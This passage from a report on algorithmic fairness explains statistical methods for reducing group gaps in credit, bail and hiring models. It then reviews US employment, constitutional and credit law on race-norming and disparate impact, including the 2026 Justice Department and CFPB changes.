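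Black men made up 76 percent of the sample. They would have made up 63.6 percent of those released under a model that included race, 69.5 percent under one that left it out, and 70.4 percent under Pope and Sydnor's method. Leaving race out still left a gap between Black men's share of the sample and their share of those released, and the method closed only about a seventh of it. The share of released men who missed a court date rose from 8.38 to 8.40 percent. This increase was tiny, but even the model with race explained less than 5 percent of the variation in missed court dates, so there was little accuracy to lose. A credit score predicts much better, so the method might reduce its accuracy more.

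Another approach is to fit the model only to white men and apply the same weights to everyone. This could help if the records are accurate for white men but biased for black men. With half of the men released, it produced a black share of 70.3 percent, almost the same as Pope and Sydnor's method. With 70 percent released, it did no better than leaving race out.

In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho studied how using consumer data to choose which restaurants to inspect can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. They found that Pope and Sydnor's method may be of limited use when the groups' features barely overlap. If almost nobody in A rents, for example, there is little data for predicting how renters in A would behave. Common machine-learning methods make the problem worse.

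Insurers can use the same idea with any kind of model. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, cite Pope and Sydnor as a forerunner and set out the formula as

price = sum, across all groups, of (group's share of the population) × (expected claims for someone with the same features in that group)

A model that leaves out group implicitly weights each group by its share among people with the same features instead. If the figures in the table were expected claims, a renter would pay 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 under that model and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 under the insurance formula. Total premiums under the formula can be above or below total expected claims if a feature matters more in one group than another, so an insurer may need to adjust the group weights.

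Lindholm and colleagues also designed a neural network for insurers that know the protected trait of only some customers. In tests on artificial data, it was about as accurate as a conventional network when the trait was known for everyone, and clearly more accurate when it was missing for many customers. Average prices can still differ between groups, because the method prevents other features from standing in for the protected trait but isn't designed to equalize those averages.

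### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. Suppose 50 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and 40 in each group would repay. One model wrongly rejects 4 applicants in A and 16 in B, so it approves 72 percent of A and 48 percent of B. Another wrongly rejects 10 in each group and approves 60 percent of both. Each model makes 20 mistakes and approves 60 people, but only the first approves the two groups at different rates.

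Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that produce the same predictions in different ways from models that produce different predictions for particular people. Only the second kind can change the gap in approval rates between groups. A lender can look for such models by varying the features, the settings or the type of model and comparing approval rates by group on past data.

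*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a lender willing to make some effort can almost certainly find a model with a smaller gap than its first one. A model with less than the best possible accuracy always has alternatives that are about as accurate but predict differently, and the first model is unlikely to have the smallest gap among them. In an American disparate impact case, a plaintiff can use an alternative with a smaller gap to challenge a firm's justification for its own model, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains.

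The argument doesn't show how much the gap can shrink. In the New York test, Pope and Sydnor's method and the model that left race out were almost equally accurate, but the share of people released who were black differed by less than one percentage point. A real difference in risk between groups also limits the search, because no equally accurate model can remove it, and fewer such models remain as accuracy approaches the best possible.

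If a lender tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by chance. The lender should measure it again on applicants it didn't use in the search. The choice of model also affects individual applicants. In the example, a lender that switches to the second model refuses six more good applicants in A.

### Penalising the gap during training

Instead of waiting for a suitable model to turn up, a modeller can penalise the gap directly. The computer then looks for the weights that minimise

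average squared error + λ × (gap between group averages)²

λ sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up to reduce the gap. In the renter example, the weight on renting becomes 4/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 it is 2, the same as in Pope and Sydnor's method. As λ grows, the weight approaches zero, so the penalised model approaches the one that ignores renting.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that such a model can sort people by irrelevant traits linked to group. They simulated 2,000 applicants to a firm that had always hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. A penalised model, given experience and hair length but not sex, nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than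 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

They found the same pattern with the records of about 9,000 applicants to an American master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An applicant's other data gave only weak clues to their sex. Even so, the penalised model newly rejected 43 applicants, including 5 women whose records resembled those of typical male applicants.

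Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate cutoffs for each group are at least as accurate as any rule that ignores group membership at the decision and approves the same share of each group. Separate cutoffs approve the people in each group who are most likely to succeed, so a different rule with the same approval rates must replace some of them with people less likely to succeed. The proof assumes that the lender knows everyone's true probability of success.

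They then compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The ratio in the table compares how often the model predicts the outcome for two groups, defined by sex or marital status. A ratio of 100 percent means the two rates are equal. The last column gives the ratio for separate cutoffs at the same accuracy as the penalised model.

| Predicted outcome | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Ratio without penalty | Ratio with penalty | Ratio with separate cutoffs |
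|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaving | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaving | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

In the marketing data and the data on departing customers, the penalised model removed most or all of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. In the credit card default data, accuracy fell by eight percentage points and the ratio got slightly worse. Lipton and colleagues note that the method they tested only approximates the best penalised model, so a closer approximation might have done better on credit, but they prove that it could not have beaten separate cutoffs.

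*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the objection to incentives. A penalised admissions model would favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This would put a woman who wanted to enter machine learning at a disadvantage and could reinforce the imbalance that the penalty was meant to reduce.

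The objection is strongest when the model includes features unrelated to the outcome. A lender can exclude hair length, and in the renters example the penalty only reduces the weight on a relevant feature. Even then, the penalty makes the model less accurate within each group. Separate cutoffs avoid this loss of accuracy, but a lender that can't lawfully use them has to compare penalised models with other models that ignore group. A search for a less discriminatory model can also select one whose gap is smaller because it favours an irrelevant trait.

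### Comparison with centring

| Method | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the group gap | Same data, same score? | Group data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Better if the whole gap is a measurement shift, worse if it is real | Equal averages | No | Every applicant's group |
| Repairing the measure | Usually better | Removes only the error it repairs | Yes | None for scoring, some for checking the result |
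| Pope and Sydnor | Slightly worse if recorded outcomes are right, better if they are biased against one group | Removes the part due to standing in for group | Yes | Group of people in the training data |
| Searching for models | About the same | Varies, with no guaranteed size | Yes | Group of people in the test data |
| Penalty in training | Worse as the penalty grows | Can approach parity | Yes | Group of people in the training data |

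American lenders often lack the group data needed for training, and whether they may use such data is partly a legal question. They could estimate each person's group from names and addresses, as some do when checking for discrimination. A wrong guess would then affect the weights used to score everyone, instead of moving one applicant's score by the full group adjustment.

But wrong guesses also weaken the correction. In the example with renters, if a lender misclassified one in five people at random, Pope and Sydnor's method would reduce the weight on renting from 4 to about 3.4 instead of 2.

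## American employment and constitutional law

An American employer may not subtract the average for an applicant's race or sex from their test score, even if measurement error explains the entire gap between groups. In 1991, Congress added a ban on this practice, known as race-norming, to Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The law is less clear about scores that aren't from tests, and about methods that use group data only while building a model.

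### What the 1991 ban covers

The ban applies to anyone who selects or refers people for jobs or promotions. They may not adjust scores on "employment related tests", use different cutoff scores, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out both subtracting group averages and the equivalent policy of setting separate cutoffs. The phrase "otherwise alter the results" is broad enough to cover standardising scores within groups and ranking people by within-group percentiles.

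The ban applies even when treating groups differently would make predictions more accurate. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that chooses fire captains with a written test and a field test. Suppose the city's records show that the written test predicts success well only for white candidates, and the field test predicts it well only for other candidates. The city would still be prohibited from giving the written test a weight of 75 percent for white candidates and 25 percent for the others.

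Affirmative action, meaning some preference for a group that has faced discrimination, is no defence either. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a city that separated its civil service exam scores by race and sex was in effect using different cutoffs. According to Bent, the ban applies even if an affirmative action plan is otherwise lawful.

### Race-norming and score bands in Chicago

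In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, a lawsuit by white firefighters, Posner (2001) wrote for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, that race-norming means altering test scores so that the average is the same for each race. Centring scores by race fits this definition. If black candidates average 100 and white candidates average 110, an employer may not rescore the average black test as 110.

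Posner's other example was an employer that adds 10 points to every black candidate's score, regardless of the group averages. The employer might believe that a black candidate could do the job as well as a white candidate who scored 10 points higher. This is the measurement-shift argument for centring, and Posner thought the law forbade this practice too. The court didn't need either example to decide the case, because Chicago had done neither, but the wording of the ban supports his reading of both.

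Chicago had instead grouped the scores on its promotion exams into bands and treated everyone in a band as tied, so a black candidate with 92 and a white candidate with 93 could count as equal. Posner compared this to ordinary rounding. On a 200-question exam marked out of 100, someone who gets 199 right has earned 99.5, but the examiner will usually record 99 or 100. Letter grades do the same on a larger scale. They help a student with 90, who gets the same A as a student with 100, but hurt a student with 89, who gets the same B as a student with 80. Posner concluded that banding removes meaningless distinctions and is unlikely to favour one group.

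The court added that an employer would be race-norming if it adopted bands to make lower black scores seem higher. That exception could matter for very wide bands, such as the one Gottfredson calculated for the Wonderlic, which covered almost the whole average gap between black and white applicants. Posner allowed bands because some score differences are too small to matter, but that reasoning is a weaker defence of a band that wide.

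### A police exam standardised by race

Chicago's police department had earlier adjusted scores by race. While designing an exam for promotion to sergeant, the city asked serving sergeants what the job required, and black and Hispanic sergeants described it differently from white ones. The city's expert therefore speculated that raw scores would need standardising to measure every candidate accurately, according to the Seventh Circuit's *U.S. v. City of Chicago* (1990). The exam included an oral interview worth 40 percent, and 3,416 candidates completed it. The city then standardised the scores for rater bias and race.

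Correcting for rater bias uses similar arithmetic to adjusting scores by race, but the case for it can be much stronger. Suppose a city randomly assigns 400 candidates to two interview panels, 200 to each, whose average marks are 70 and 76. If the standard deviation is 10, the standard error of the difference is one point. Almost all of the six-point gap must then come from one panel marking more harshly, so subtracting each panel's average is accurate. Race isn't randomly assigned, so a racial gap of the same size doesn't show that the exam is at fault.

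In 1990 the Seventh Circuit let the promotions go ahead without deciding whether the city should have standardised the scores. *Petit v. City of Chicago* (Hart, 1998) describes the lawsuit that followed, in which 326 officers and their union challenged the list the city had used to promote 458 people between December 1988 and September 1991. According to a 2002 ruling in the same case, the city adjusted the scores to give each racial group about the same share of the top 500 places as it had of all candidates. A city can pursue that goal whether or not the exam is biased.

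In *Petit v. City of Chicago* (Evans, 2003), the court ruled for the city, accepting that a large, racially divided city had a compelling need for a diverse police force. It also described standardising scores as removing an advantage that white officers had on the test. The officers had sued under the Constitution, and the last promotions came two months before the 1991 ban became law, so the case didn't test the ban.

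Chicago's fire department fared worse in court over a similar practice. It promoted 209 lieutenants from separate racial lists based on a 1986 exam. The appeals court noted in *Biondo v. City of Chicago Illinois* that the department did not defend the lists as a remedy for past discrimination or a way to achieve diversity. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Biondo v. City of Chicago*, a jury found in 2000 that the department had discriminated. Later juries awarded 19 people about $5.1 million, but the appeals court set the awards aside as excessive in 2004.

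### Different fitness standards for men and women

The 1991 ban lists sex alongside race, yet some employers have set different fitness standards for men and women. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer did 29, lost his chance to become an agent, and sued. A trial judge ruled for him, but in *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, overturned the decision and sent the case back. It held that an employer may set different standards if they reflect physiological differences between the sexes and are equally demanding for both.

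The FBI's cutoffs of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women are hard to reconcile with a law that forbids different cutoffs by sex. The court reasoned that a man who does 30 and a woman who does 14 are equally fit, so the FBI was applying one standard to everyone. Growth charts, with their separate norms for boys and girls, rely on a similar idea. The argument works if the employer wants to know how fit someone is for their sex, but not if the employer needs to know whether they can lift a 40-kilogram load.

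In June 2025 the US Army introduced a fitness test that holds men and women in 21 combat specialties to the same standard but still scores them separately in other jobs. Courts have generally held that Title VII doesn't cover uniformed soldiers, so the Army had more freedom than the FBI did. The Fourth Circuit's exception depends on physiological differences between the sexes, so it doesn't support separate cutoffs by race.

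### Whether a hiring algorithm counts as a test

Bent argues that the ban doesn't reach a score that a machine-learning model computes from existing records. Congress referred to "employment related tests" in the ban but used the broader term "employment practice" in the disparate impact rules of the same act. Disability law also lists employment tests separately from other selection criteria. The 1991 debates concerned ability tests such as the GATB, which state employment offices had scored by race.

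Bent gives the example of an employer with a valid affirmative action plan that interviews white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. In his view, the ban allows this because a grade average isn't an employment test. By the same reasoning, the ban wouldn't cover a model that predicts success from grades and work history.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, agrees that the ban might not cover a model that uses records, such as the information on a résumé, rather than responses to assigned tasks. On that reading, an employer would break the ban by centring scores from an online puzzle, but might not by centring scores from a résumé model. Courts might not accept this distinction, since the arithmetic and the effect on applicants are the same. Kim noted that there was no case law yet on efforts to remove bias from such models.

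Even if the ban doesn't apply, an employer still has to comply with Title VII's general rule against refusing to hire someone "because of" their race or sex.

### When a race-aware model discriminates

Bent believes that an employer that instructs a model to reduce racial gaps breaks this general rule, unless it has a legal justification. The instruction is a deliberate human decision based on race, even if the motive is good. A rejected applicant could prove that race made the difference by having the model run again without the instruction.

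Subtracting group averages makes discrimination even easier to prove. If Ana had been applying for a job instead of a loan, she could show that her raw score would have passed.

The employer could then try to justify the adjustment as affirmative action. Bent relies on two Supreme Court decisions, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). They allowed voluntary plans if the workforce had a clear imbalance and the plan did not unnecessarily harm other workers or continue indefinitely to maintain a particular balance. Bent thinks many race-aware models could meet these conditions, although one that enforces equal selection rates might need an end date.

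Kim objects that Bent assumes discrimination before establishing that it has occurred. Suppose supervisors consistently gave black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. An employer that removes these ratings from a model's training data is considering race, but it doesn't judge any applicant by race. White applicants lose an advantage that came from biased ratings. Kim compares this to recruiting more widely, which an appeals court found was not discrimination even though it meant more competition for existing candidates.

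Kim also disputes that running a model twice shows what would have happened to an applicant. Designers choose among many datasets, features and methods, so there is no single correct model to serve as a baseline, and even a small change in the training data can reverse the result for a particular person. This is a good argument when race influences a model's design, but it doesn't help an employer that subtracts group averages from a finished score, because the raw score is the baseline. Kim also concludes that transforming scores by race to produce proportional results is likely unlawful.

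Using race only in training is harder to classify. Kim thinks an employer can defend removing a feature that is unreliable or reflects past discrimination, but has a weaker defence if software keeps removing features until the racial gap disappears. By that standard, Pope and Sydnor's method is reasonably defensible, because it changes a feature's weight only to stop the feature from standing in for race. Penalizing the gap between groups during training is harder to defend, because its stated aim is equal results.

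*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) considers similar questions under the Constitution. A state that labels white defendants high-risk at a score of 6 and black defendants only at 8 treats them differently by race. But Hellman argues that the Constitution may allow a model to use race to determine which other facts are relevant. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones, the model could count it only for white defendants.

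Hellman supports this with two comparisons. A trial court found that the census does not violate the Constitution by recording people's race, apparently because the effects on any individual are indirect. Police may also search for a suspect of a particular race if a witness described one, because they are relying on the witness's description rather than on a belief about that race. Hellman acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice.

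Centring fails by both comparisons because it directly changes a person's score and relies on a generalisation about everyone in the group, such as the belief that the test underrates them all by 60 points. But Hellman's distinction between setting separate cutoffs for each group and using other facts differently for each group can be hard to apply in practice. Two models fitted to different racial groups usually have different starting values as well as different weights. A different starting value moves everyone in one group by the same number of points, just as centring does.

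The table applies these arguments to centring at different stages.

| What the employer centres by race | Bent | Kim | Hellman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' test scores | Banned | Likely unlawful | Disparate treatment, like separate cutoffs |
| Applicants' scores from existing records | Disparate treatment, but affirmative action might justify it | Likely unlawful | Disparate treatment, like separate cutoffs |
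| Past employees' ratings, used only to train a model | Disparate treatment if it changes who gets hired, but affirmative action might justify it | Easier to defend if evidence shows the ratings are biased | Possibly lawful, because the effect on applicants is indirect |

### What the Supreme Court has said about group averages

The Supreme Court has ruled against an employer that relied on an accurate group average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer took about 15 percent more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that women live longer on average but ruled that the policy violated Title VII, which protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, so they had paid more without collecting a pension for longer.

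An employer therefore can't defend centring just by showing that its group averages are correct. *Manhart* also rules out the opposite adjustment, statistical discrimination, which marks down applicants for belonging to a lower-scoring group. The trial judge in the FBI case had relied on *Manhart*, so the Fourth Circuit had to explain why the push-up test was different.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam. The top ten candidates for lieutenant were all white, and the top nine for captain included seven who were white and two who were Hispanic. The city discarded the results because it wanted to avoid harming lower-scoring groups and feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted on account of the successful candidates' race. The city could have justified its decision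 only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, which it lacked.

The Court reasoned from the 1991 ban that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it also may not take the larger step of discarding the test to get a different racial result, unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Under *Ricci*, good intentions therefore don't make a racial adjustment lawful.

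Kim and Hellman read the rest of the decision narrowly. The firefighters had spent months studying for an exam that the city had promised to use, so discarding it harmed identifiable people who had relied on that promise. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. On this reading, *Ricci* doesn't stop an employer from repairing a score or choosing a different model for future applicants.

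The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also limits public employers. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use race no more than necessary. This rule doesn't apply to private employers, who still have to follow Title VII.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court found the universities' diversity goals too vague for judges to measure. It also objected that the policies counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that ignoring race will not end racial inequality.

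The decision concerned admissions, but it weakens the basis of the 2003 ruling for Chicago's police department. That ruling relied on *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), where the Supreme Court accepted diversity as a reason for considering race in law school admissions. A government can still use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Chicago's fire department successfully defended its promotions on this ground in 2001. The white firefighters conceded that the department had long discriminated on purpose, and in 1987 only 2.6 percent of its captains were black. The plan raised the black share of promotions to captain from 14 to 20 percent. Posner noted that such a plan must end once the effects of past discrimination have largely disappeared.

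A public employer that wanted to centre a score not covered by the 1991 ban would therefore need evidence of its own past discrimination. Evidence that the score was inaccurate might not be enough. Even if a court accepted correcting an error as a compelling reason, the employer would probably have to show that it couldn't fix the error by a race-neutral method, such as recording the missing information.

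### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

Fear of disparate impact claims was one reason the employment offices had race-normed the GATB. Such a claim has three stages. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that has less unequal results and that the employer refuses to adopt. Software often uses the 80 percent ratio as a test at the first stage, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the ratio is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

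On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the commission's rules on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that because almost every hiring method produces unequal results for some group, employers that fear lawsuits will make decisions by race. It also argues that the government may not pressure employers to do what it couldn't lawfully do itself. It concludes that employers should be liable only when unequal results point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

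This goes further than the Supreme Court has gone in employment cases.

| Question | What Congress or the Supreme Court has decided | What the Justice Department argues |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer be liable without intending to discriminate? | Yes, under *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and the 1991 act; *Ricci* left the constitutional question open | Only if the results suggest likely intentional discrimination |
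| How can an employer justify a test with unequal results? | By showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity | By showing that it rationally serves a valid purpose; aptitude tests are presumed to qualify |
| Can an employer adopt a neutral method because it narrows a racial gap? | *Ricci* lets employers consider fairness to all races when designing a test | Not if the purpose is to change the racial balance |
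| Can an employer adopt an affirmative action plan? | Yes, within the limits of *Weber* and *Johnson* | Later rulings may have undercut those cases, and federal rules may not encourage racial preferences |

The office relies partly on recent cases about other laws. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a section of the Voting Rights Act that prohibits certain discriminatory results, and held that a state is liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office would read Title VII the same way. It also quotes a sentence about resolving a tension with "our colorblind Constitution" from *Allen v. Milligan*, a voting case decided a week before the office's opinion. The office replaces the sentence's original subject with disparate impact and Title VII.

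In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a Title VII case, the Court held that members of a majority group don't need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. The office acknowledges that *Ames* covered only disparate treatment, but argues that under the Court's reasoning, white workers and men also have equal rights to bring disparate impact claims.

The office's most direct support comes from Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice signed. He warned that disparate impact rules and equal protection would eventually conflict, and suggested that the rules might survive as a way to uncover hidden discrimination. The majority in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) was more moderate. It allowed disparate impact claims in housing but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

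The office's reading faces strong objections. In *Griggs*, the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the employer because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, saying that it was restoring the meaning "business necessity" had before a 1989 decision that favoured employers. Treating any rational practice as necessary gives "business necessity" little force. The office responds that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

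*Ricci* is also weaker support than the office suggests. The office describes New Haven as unable to avoid one kind of liability without risking another. But the Supreme Court found that the city lacked strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case, so it could have used the results. The office replies in a footnote that the city's mistake shows how the law pushes employers to act on race.

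The main dispute for employers is whether trying to reduce a racial gap is itself discrimination. The office says that even a neutral method discriminates if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and cites *Callais* and Justice Alito's dissent from a decision not to hear a case. Kim points instead to *Inclusive Communities*, in which the majority said that awareness of race doesn't automatically make an effort to address racial inequality unlawful. If courts adopt the office's view, an employer that chooses the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models could be held liable for discrimination, even though neither model uses race.

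The opinion doesn't affect the 1991 ban, but it reduces one of the original incentives for race-norming, because employers have less reason to adjust raw test scores if they can easily defend them. The opinion would also weaken Bent's defence of race-aware hiring models, which relies partly on the federal affirmative action rules that the office considers unlawful. Federal agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts don't have to follow them, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves.

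## Credit law in the United States and Europe

An American lender may not subtract race or sex averages from credit scores, and a European lender usually may not either. The laws differ more on scores that ignore group membership but still put one group at a disadvantage. European law requires the lender to justify such a score. American lending rules did much the same for almost 50 years, until the federal consumer bureau changed them in 2026.

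### Centring under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the law to other traits, including race, colour, religion, national origin and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. With a few exceptions, the regulation's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering these traits "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants".

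A lender that adds 30 points to the score of everyone in group B breaks this rule, even if B's scores are 30 points too low. Centring the features also breaks it, because the lender needs to know each applicant's group to calculate the score. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) makes the same point about scoring models: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable."

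This ban is broader than the 1991 ban on race-norming in employment, which may cover only tests. A lender can't avoid the credit ban by arguing that its score comes from existing records, since nearly all credit scores do. It is less clear whether the credit ban covers Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses race or sex as a variable only while the lender builds the model.

A lender can't avoid the ban by using a stand-in for the forbidden trait. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) treats it as intentional discrimination to choose a neutral trait because that trait correlates with a protected one. Its example is an employer that targets workers with a particular pension status because they are likely to be older. By the same reasoning, a lender may not guess applicants' race from their names and addresses and then subtract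 racial group averages from their scores.

Lenders usually can't ask about an applicant's race or sex either. According to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual for bank examiners, they may do so only for limited purposes, such as testing their own compliance. For home loans, however, the CFPB requires lenders to ask for ethnicity, race and sex. These answers can reveal a gap between groups, but the lender may not use them to score applicants.

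### The allowance for age

A lender may use age in a credit score if the scoring system is statistically sound and doesn't count age against applicants aged 62 or older. If the lender gives points by age category, these applicants must get at least as many points as the most favoured younger category.

Suppose three equally large groups of applicants have these average scores: 650 for those under 30, 690 for those aged 30 to 61, and 730 for those aged 62 or older. Centring would add 40 points to the youngest group's scores and subtract 40 from the oldest group's. The subtraction is unlawful. If the lender adds 40 points to the youngest group's scores, it must add at least 40 to the oldest group's as well. The oldest group's average then rises to at least 770, and the gap between the two groups remains at least 80 points.

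The lender must also check regularly that its scores still predict risk, for example by comparing late-payment rates at different scores. Extra points for young applicants would be hard to defend if those applicants default more often.

Separate scorecards are a better use of age. In the CFPB's example, a lender has one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, so it can weight a feature differently for each age group. Five years of credit history is long for a 24-year-old but short for a 50-year-old, and the Federal Reserve found that length of history partly stood in for age. The system doesn't count as scoring age as long as the scorecard used for older applicants covers a wide age range.

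A lender can fit a separate scorecard to each group's actual defaults, which preserves any real difference in risk between the groups, whereas centring forces their average scores to be equal. Lenders in the United States cannot legally use separate scorecards for women and men, so they could not use the models that raised most women's scores in the Dominican Republic.

Loan officers who use their own judgement have less freedom to consider age, but they may use it to interpret other facts. For example, a short employment record matters less if the applicant is young and has only just started working. Doctors use age similarly when they read a growth chart.

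### Special purpose credit programmes

The main exception to the ban allows a lender to reserve some credit for a group that has trouble getting it. Government bodies, non-profit organisations and for-profit lenders can all offer these special purpose credit programmes, but Congress requires the for-profit ones to meet "special social needs" and follow the regulator's standards.

Before 2026, a bank could limit a credit programme to applicants of one race or sex. It needed a written plan and had to show that, under its usual standards, those applicants probably wouldn't get the credit or would get it on worse terms. Suppose a bank kept its ordinary cutoff at 680 but approved members of B at 650 under such a programme. Using the earlier figures, B's approval rate would rise from about 21 to 42 percent, as it does under centring. A's would stay at about 65.5 percent, because the bank wouldn't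 raise A's cutoff to 710 as centring does.

The programme's justification also differs from the argument for centring, which is that the group's scores are too low. The bank would instead have to show that the group lacked access to credit.

Since July 2026, a for-profit programme "shall not use the race, color, national origin, or sex" of applicants to decide who is eligible. The lender must also show that the people it wants to help would otherwise not get the credit at all, so a programme can no longer exist just to offer better terms. For other protected traits, such as religion, the lender needs evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused because of that trait. By providing this evidence, the lender could come close to admitting that its ordinary lending is discriminatory.

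In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer these programmes. Their notice, *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026), cites the new rule and the Supreme Court's decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The Federal Reserve, which had also signed the statement, withdrew it separately, according to Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*.

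Some banks had already ended their programmes, according to Place's *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (2026). ICBA, a trade group for community banks, had opposed the new limits, telling the CFPB that programmes would do less to expand credit in underserved areas if they couldn't consider race or sex (*Agencies rescind SPCP statement*, 2026). Regulation B still allows non-profit and government programmes to consider them, although the Constitution limits what governments can do.

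### The end of the effects test

The same 2026 rule removed disparate impact, which lending rules call the "effects test", from Regulation B. The lender in the earlier example refuses everyone with less than five years of credit history, which excludes most recent immigrants. Before the change, this policy could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate, unless it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy couldn't meet as well.

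The CFPB issued the new rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. It states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" to deciding whether a lender has discriminated. The commentary allows a challenge to a neutral criterion only when the criterion is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by a protected trait. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

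The legal dispute is about what Congress meant. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. The Justice Department argues that these words refer to a lender's reasons, not to the results of its policies. The employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims also contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect", but the Act does not.

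Opponents cite the Act's history. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts should use the employment case *Griggs* as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress later amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test.

The lack of any wording about results seriously weakens the opponents' case, because the Supreme Court looks for such wording. But in 2018 the Justice Department office that now rejects the old reading advised the CFPB that it was reasonable. At that time, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They now decide for themselves what a law means, so neither the CFPB's old reading nor its new one binds them.

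The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against many lenders that aren't banks, has taken the same position as the CFPB. It announced on 7 August that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims, and it changed three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. It will still pursue intentional discrimination.

### Lawsuits and state laws

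Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in the District of Columbia on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software. Companies like these can lose business if lenders have less reason to check their models for gaps between groups.

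The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that Judge Beryl Howell set a deadline of 12 January 2027 for the final written arguments. It expects the loser to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

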